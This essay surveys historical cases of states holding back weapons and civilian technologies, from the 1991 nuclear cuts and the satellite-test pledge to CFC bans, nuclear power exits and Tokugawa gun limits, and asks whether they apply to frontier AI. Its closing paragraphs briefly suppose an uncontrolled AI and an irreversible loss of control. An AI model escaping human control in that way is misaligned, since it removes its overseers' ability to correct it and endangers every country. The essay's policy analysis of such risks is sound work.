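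### The nuclear cuts of 1991

In September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its ships. The American cuts included roughly 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. Gorbachev announced matching cuts eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

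The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. No treaty required this, and neither side could verify what the other did. The exchange removed far more weapons than the test moratorium did, with less checking.

Giving up tactical nuclear weapons was easier because each side had its own reasons to get rid of them. The Soviet Union was falling apart and had some of these weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that keeping control of them was a top concern in Moscow, and that Washington had much the same reasons for acting. A warhead that rebels might seize is a danger to the government that owns it. Both countries also kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so giving up the tactical ones left neither vulnerable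 to attack.

Politics at home helped too. A small team in each capital worked out the policy, which left opponents little time to organise. The US State Department took no part until the last moment. Bush's announcement also let Gorbachev present his cuts as part of an exchange, when they might otherwise have looked like a sign of weakness.

The cuts were not verified, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative says it is difficult to tell whether the two countries fully complied or intend to maintain them. Most outside estimates put Russia's tactical arsenal at more than 1,000 warheads today. The United States kept some of the warheads for its sea-launched cruise missiles in storage and did not decide to retire them until 2010. Both governments had reasons to remove the weapons most likely to fall into the wrong hands, but those reasons did not apply to every tactical weapon.

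### The pledge not to blow up satellites

On 18 April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to carry out destructive tests of missiles that fly straight up from Earth to hit a satellite. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test five months earlier (Kimball 2022, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*). Debris from a test can remain in orbit for decades and hit other satellites. In June 2022 the International Space Station had to move to avoid some of the Russian debris.

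The American promise covers very little. The United States can still own these missiles, fire them at an empty point in space, and develop other ways to disable satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that the tests it gave up have little value. The United States also has more satellites than any other country, so it has the most to lose from debris. In public-goods terms, it bears enough of the harm to make restraint worthwhile even if no other country joins.

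Six allies and partners (Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea) joined the pledge within six months, according to Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). More than 30 states have now made the pledge, but few of them gave anything up. Austria, for example, said when it joined in 2023 that it had never developed the ability to carry out a destructive anti-satellite test, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests*.

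In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting the halt, with nine against and nine abstentions. But only the United States, Russia, China and India have shown that they can destroy a satellite with such a missile, and the last three supported neither the pledge nor the resolution when Secure World Foundation published *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*. The foundation's 2026 review, *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report*, found that 13 countries were developing ways to attack or interfere with satellites, and it examines reports that China may have a new interceptor missile. The pledge may have strengthened a norm against making debris, but it has not persuaded Russia, China or India, which would have to give something up to join.

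### Countries that gave up the bomb

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It secretly made six bombs, mainly in the 1980s, while it was fighting Cuban- and Soviet-backed forces in Angola. Its leaders hoped that revealing or testing a bomb in a crisis would pressure Western governments to come to their aid.

F. W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear weapons programme to end after he became president in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the bombs were an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Some historians suspect that the white government also did not want a black-majority government to inherit them. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. International inspectors checked the records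 and facilities and accepted that the weapons were gone.

None of South Africa's neighbours had nuclear weapons, so it was not in a race when it gave up its own. Its decision is good evidence that a government can dismantle a weapon once the threat that prompted it has passed, but weak evidence that a government would do so while a rival was building the same weapon.

Many more countries stopped before they had a bomb. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that most were abandoned. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

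However, the count includes programmes that never got far, and some of the states that stopped had help or faced pressure. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their efforts under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s under an agreement in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so it may not have given up a usable deterrent, but other governments may take its experience as a warning.

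### Did any state give up a weapon it thought decisive?

The table compares the cases and gives the game that best fits each one. The choice of game is a judgement, because nobody can observe a government's payoffs directly.

| Case | What the state gave up | Value to its owner | Did rivals follow? | Closest game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | All offensive work | Low beside nuclear weapons | No, the Soviet Union expanded in secret | Harmony for the US, prisoner's dilemma for the Soviet Union |
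| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | All test explosions | High | Yes, until the Soviet Union resumed | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
| US atmospheric tests, 1963 | Tests above ground | Moderate, as underground tests continued | The Soviet Union did, France and China did not | Stag hunt |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Perhaps 17,000 warheads on the two sides | Low and falling | Yes, within eight days | Close to harmony |
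| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Destructive tests of one type of missile | Low | Allies did, Russia, China and India did not | Harmony for the US |
| South Africa's bombs, from 1989 | All six bombs | Low once the threat had faded | It had no nuclear rival | None, as it was not in a race |

None of these states gave up a weapon it believed would decide a conflict with a rival still building that weapon. The test moratorium came closest, because the Pentagon thought testing was essential to American superiority. But the United States kept its whole arsenal and continued its research, and the moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union decided it had more to gain from testing.

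The hydrogen bomb did seem decisive, and the United States chose not to give it up. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the United States not to develop it. They hoped that American restraint would set an example, and argued that the existing atomic arsenal could deter the Soviets even if they built the new bomb first. President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. When they said yes, he decided to go ahead. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union, which had already been working on its own, tested a comparable bomb in 1955. In game theory terms, the scientists thought that S, the payoff for holding back alone, was bearable, but Truman disagreed.

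Maas warns against concluding that states only give up useless weapons. People forget the weapons that governments never built, such as the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. They also tend to assume that a weapon a government abandoned could never have worked. In Tucker's account, the biological weapons that the United States gave up had performed well in trials, which supports Maas's point.

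Maas thinks that states have restrained themselves more often than rational self-interest would predict. The six cases above don't support that claim, because in each one the government had good reasons of its own to stop. They are better evidence for his other conclusion, that restraint has been more common than people at the time expected. Governments can misjudge how useful a weapon is, and the Joint Chiefs overstated how much the country would lose by giving up germ weapons and atmospheric tests. But in both cases the president could overrule or reassure them because the country still had a nuclear deterrent.

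## When have states held back a civilian technology, and do the precedents apply to AI?

Companies build most AI for paying customers, so a government that held it back would lose products and profits as well as a possible weapon. Governments have given up civilian technologies before, sometimes without waiting for other countries to do the same. The cost has ranged from almost nothing to billions of dollars a year.

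### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as propellants in many spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In a September 1976 report, the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway, and in March 1978 they banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. The Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs worldwide, followed in 1987.

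The American ban cost little because companies were already switching. Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, had announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978) reports that CFC releases from sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a 41% drop before the ban took effect. CPSC, the federal consumer safety regulator, expected the phase-out to affect a third to a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold each year, because most of the rest already used other propellants.

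The ban cut CFC use in American sprays by about 95% and nearly halved the country's total CFC consumption, according to the Federal Register (1993). It is still in force. Canada, Sweden and Norway also banned most CFC sprays, while the European Community only reduced their use. But the United States left most other uses, such as refrigeration, largely unregulated until the treaty, because substitutes were harder to find. By the earlier formula, a country acts alone when the harm it prevents at home exceeds its own cost. For spray cans, the cost was so low that even a small American share of the harm exceeded it.

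### Research that could start a pandemic

Virologists sometimes make a virus more dangerous to learn how a pandemic might begin. This is one kind of "gain-of-function" research. In 2011 a Dutch team and an American team reported altering bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at US government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. The National Institutes of Health stopped 21 projects but later let 10 continue. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review such projects case by case. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause.

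The 2014 pause limited development, which few AI rules do. The government adopted it without a promise from any other country, and no other major government announced a matching pause. It cost little money, but some virologists objected that it was delaying work on vaccines and on detecting dangerous strains. The government could stop the experiments by not paying for them. Frontier AI companies spend their own money, so a government would have to forbid their work.

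Scientists had organised their own pause four decades earlier, as Vermeer describes in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe could cause cancer. They agreed to halt certain experiments, and researchers everywhere complied. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume.

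Vermeer thinks the pause succeeded because the researchers were few, shared the same norms and agreed about the risks. Those conditions did not hold for human embryo editing. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. His work breached Chinese regulations, and some of his colleagues had known about it. China sentenced him to three years in prison. When other scientists called for a worldwide moratorium, many leading researchers opposed it.

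### Leaving nuclear power

Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power when it was already supplying electricity. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, between 70% and 80% of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three referendum questions. Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany got about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan set off huge protests, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided to close every plant, and the last three shut down in April 2023.

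*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, cites an estimate of the cost of the German decision. Closing half of the nuclear plants raised the cost of producing electricity by $1.6 billion a year and caused $1.8 billion a year in climate damage. It also caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution, because coal replaced some of the nuclear power. The closures reduced the costs of nuclear waste and accident risk by only $0.2 billion a year. If each life is worth $7 million, the lowest official American value, the total cost was about $11 billion a year, or 55 times the benefit.

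The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators made new plants very expensive. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts estimates that with better regulation, nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. If a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, switched from coal to nuclear, the country would save $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 early deaths. Replacing natural gas instead would save little money and avoid about 2,000 early deaths. These figures assume that Americans could build reactors as cheaply as South Koreans do, which nobody has shown.

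Nuclear exits are good evidence that a democracy will give up something valuable without a treaty, but not that it will judge its own interest correctly, since on these estimates Germany harmed itself. Spain, Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan also decided to phase out nuclear power, but France still got about 70% of its electricity from reactors, and China and India kept building them. Germany could tolerate this because French reactors gave France no power over it, and it could buy French electricity when it needed to.

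Italy's exit from nuclear power has lasted more than 35 years but may end soon. In 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan for new reactors. Zenou writes in *Forza atomica* that Giorgia Meloni's government now wants to reverse the ban. According to Coda Story, the government argues that technology, the climate and geopolitics have all changed since the referendums. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025.

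### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Tokugawa Japan (1603–1867) a popular example of a country that gave up a superior weapon. Japanese armies had used tens of thousands of guns when they invaded Korea in 1592. In 1607 the Tokugawa government required all gunsmiths to move to one city and get its permission before filling an order. It then paid them salaries whether or not they made guns.

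Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that Japan never outlawed guns. The government kept ordering 250 to 300 small guns every two years, which adds up to at most 15,000 in a century, enough for 3% of Japan's half a million samurai. Historians of rural Japan, such as David Howell, have found that villagers also kept many guns for hunting and for driving animals away from crops. Japan restricted gun production and stopped improving its guns, but it didn't give them up.

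Japan could restrict guns mainly because it was at peace. The shoguns had defeated their rivals at home, and no foreign power threatened the country for more than two centuries. Henry VIII of England also tried to restrict guns, limiting them in 1523 to people who earned at least £100 a year. But when he went to war with France in 1543, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have them.

Japan's neglect of guns left it poorly defended in 1853, when American warships arrived to demand trade. Its coastal cannons were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds, while the American guns fired 64-pound shot. The shogunate fell 14 years later, and the next government quickly built a modern army. Other countries had kept improving their guns, so Japan could not sustain its restraint after one of them arrived.

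### How much value have people refused?

Germany's exit from nuclear power is one of the cases in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The group looked for instances where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. It found candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking other people, then studied the most promising. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises the three cases the group has investigated.

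| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents turned voters against it |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but not praised for speed |

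Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts puts the cost at $1–10 billion a year. Before 2006, a taboo kept scientists from publishing more than one or two papers a year on it. Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Opponents still stopped both of the outdoor experiments researchers attempted between 2010 and early 2023. In 2025, a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor tests.

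Sources disagree about whether this restraint did any harm. AI Impacts thinks the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of letting the planet warm. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) is less confident that anyone could manage those risks, because it considers current governance systems unfit for balancing human, technological and ecological security. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* questions even research into geoengineering, partly on the grounds that climate change has done only marginal harm to societies so far. If that is right, the benefits people have forgone are worth much less than trillions.

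A vaccine challenge trial deliberately exposes vaccinated volunteers to a disease, so researchers don't have to wait for people to catch it. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have made COVID-19 vaccines available two months sooner. By spreading the pandemic's $10–22 trillion cost to the United States evenly over 25 months, it estimates that those two months would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. A second method, which compares monthly deaths before and after the vaccine, gives only 20,000 lives saved. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that put the time saved at one to eight months. The ethicist Alex John London, in *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs HRPPs*, doubts that the trials would have saved any time, since researchers would still have had to test the vaccines' safety in older people.

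In the United States, a review board must approve a clinical trial before it begins. The public blames the board if volunteers die but credits the researchers if a vaccine arrives early. Boards therefore tend to be cautious, even when a delay causes many more deaths than it prevents. A regulator that had to approve each new AI model would probably face the same incentives. It might resist pressure to race but also block systems that would do more good than harm.

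These estimates measure what the world lost, which may be far more than any single actor could have gained by going ahead. AI Impacts thinks geoengineering would bring a large country a net benefit of around $10 billion a year, at most 1% of the benefit to the world. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this gap as its biggest reason for doubting that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The winner of an AI race would probably keep a much larger share of the value.

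### Forgotten technologies and unwanted ones

Maas's point about forgotten weapons also applies to technology in general, and his Verfassungsblog essay concludes that people underestimate how often restraint happens. Few have heard of the nuclear-powered aircraft that the United States abandoned, or of a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee cancelled. Some projects left no public record. Other technologies are so completely absent today that nobody realises a government once considered them. In one of Maas's examples, from the early 1990s, the US military's research agency ended a ten-year AI programme to build "machines that think" and put the money into more practical computing.

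The opposite mistake is to count technologies that hardly anyone wanted, since dropping a technology takes little restraint when something better is available. Maas's list includes an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to relay radio signals, a job that communications satellites soon did better. AI Impacts lists airships among the cases it might study, although aeroplanes had replaced them for most purposes.

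Both mistakes can occur at once. Suppose governments considered 100 dangerous technologies and abandoned 60, but records survive for only 20 of those 60. A historian who compares those 20 with the 40 that governments built will conclude that governments abandon dangerous technologies a third of the time, when the true rate is 60%. Suppose also that only 20 of the 100 technologies were very valuable, and that governments abandoned two of them. The rate that matters for AI is then 10%, lower than either figure.

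Nobody has a complete list of cases from which to calculate the real rates of restraint. AI Impacts chose cases because someone had held back, so its studies show that restraint is possible and suggest what causes it, but they can't show how common it is. The same weakness applies to the CFC ban, the research pause, the nuclear exits and the Japanese limits on guns, which are well known because a government acted.

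### How AI compares

The table sets frontier AI beside the civilian cases and two of the weapons cases. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Military value | Profit before the dangerous stage | Number of developers | Can rivals see it? | Clear line to stop at? | Public aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC sprays | None | High, with cheap substitutes | Many | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Gain-of-function research | Low | Little | Few | Barely | Blurred | Moderate |
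| Nuclear power | Some, through bomb materials | High | Few | Yes | Yes | Strong in Germany and Italy |
| Guns in Japan | High in war, low in peace | Some | Few, after the move to one city | Partly | No | Mostly among samurai |
| US biological weapons | Low beside nuclear weapons | None | One government | Barely | Yes | Strong |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | High | None | Three governments | Mostly | Yes | Strong |
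| Frontier AI | Very high | Very high | Few | Data centres yes, abilities no | No | Growing |

Military value is the biggest obstacle. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control depends on how desirable and how feasible it is. States find it desirable when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, which is why they have largely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. Their paper *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* also cites a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that states mostly kept to the laws of war when their enemies did and that "unilateral restraint is rare." None of the civilian cases tested this, because no country that gave up CFC sprays or nuclear power was in an arms race over them at the time.

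Profit is another difference between AI and these precedents. Maas thinks states have found it easier to abandon projects that were long and uncertain and made no money until they were finished. The biologists who paused their DNA experiments had no large industry to protect. AI companies earn money from each generation of models and use it to build the next. If governments limited more powerful models, the companies could keep selling their existing ones, so they would lose less than the makers of a banned product. But investors who had paid for data centres in the hope of AGI would still lose a great deal.

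AI Impacts found that government restrictions on the use of nuclear power also slowed its development, because builders learn to make reactors cheaper and safer by building more of them. The group is unsure how far this applies to AI. A company could keep improving its models in its own data centres even if a government stopped it from selling them.

The small number of leading developers makes restraint easier. Scharre and Lamberth list the number of states that must agree as one of the main influences on whether an agreement is feasible, and the Cold War treaties were easier to reach because only two superpowers mattered. The United States and China hold a similar position at the frontier of AI. But this advantage may fade as training becomes more efficient. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from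 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a system that only a few companies can train today would need a sixteenth of the computing power in three years.

Better methods also make it hard to set a limit on AI that remains adequate. Bans work best when they are simple, as with poison gas. Rules that allowed aircraft and submarines but restricted how states could use them in war broke down once obeying them became a disadvantage in the fighting. A ban on all AI would be far too broad, because AI is closer to electricity than to a single weapon. A ban on training runs above a certain size would be clear enough, but a limit that was safe when governments set it could be dangerous three years later.

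Rivals can see some stages of a technology's development more easily than others. AI Impacts observes that anyone can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, while a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. Inspectors could check the software, but Scharre and Lamberth warn that a state could change it as soon as the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre find it more attractive to restrict access to large amounts of computing power, because chips are physical objects that governments can control.

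Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with four other technologies.

| Technology | Serious safety or security risks? | Hard to enter the field? | Physical parts to control? | How governing it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Far fewer states have the bomb than experts once feared |
| Internet | Few at first | Less and less | Yes | Private bodies set the standards, mostly successfully |
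| Encryption | Yes | No | No | Controls failed |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | The 1970s pause held, but limits on editing embryos did not |

The encryption case suggests that software is hard to control. For about two decades, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined buyers got it anyway, and American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. In Vermeer's terms, training a frontier model currently resembles nuclear technology because it requires rare and expensive equipment. Once someone has published or stolen the finished model, controlling it is more like controlling encryption.

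Public aversion to AI is growing, and the history of nuclear power suggests that it could help hold the technology back. AI Impacts found that small groups first blocked single plants, such as one at Bodega Bay in California, and then built national movements. Opponents of data centres have begun the same way. But most people never used a reactor themselves, whereas many use AI every day and might object to losing it.

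The nuclear test moratorium is the closest precedent for the rivalry between states over AI, because two hostile powers both stopped something they valued. But it involved no profits, and an explosion is much easier to define than a dangerous model. Nuclear power is closest in the money involved and the size of the facilities. Gain-of-function research is closest in the type of danger, since one escaped virus could cause a pandemic, just as one uncontrolled AI could harm every country. In most other cases the danger grew with the amount of the technology in use, so a country that gave it up became somewhat safer even if others did not. Germany reduced its risk of a nuclear accident by closing its own reactors, but a country that stopped building frontier AI would still be exposed to AI built elsewhere.

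No case in the table combines high military value, large profits at every step and the lack of a clear place to stop. AI can also increasingly do much of the research needed to improve itself, which no earlier technology could. This could leave governments less time to react than before. German and Italian voters turned against nuclear power after accidents in other countries, and their governments then had years to close the plants. An AI accident could have the same effect on public opinion, but only if it came before an irreversible loss of control.
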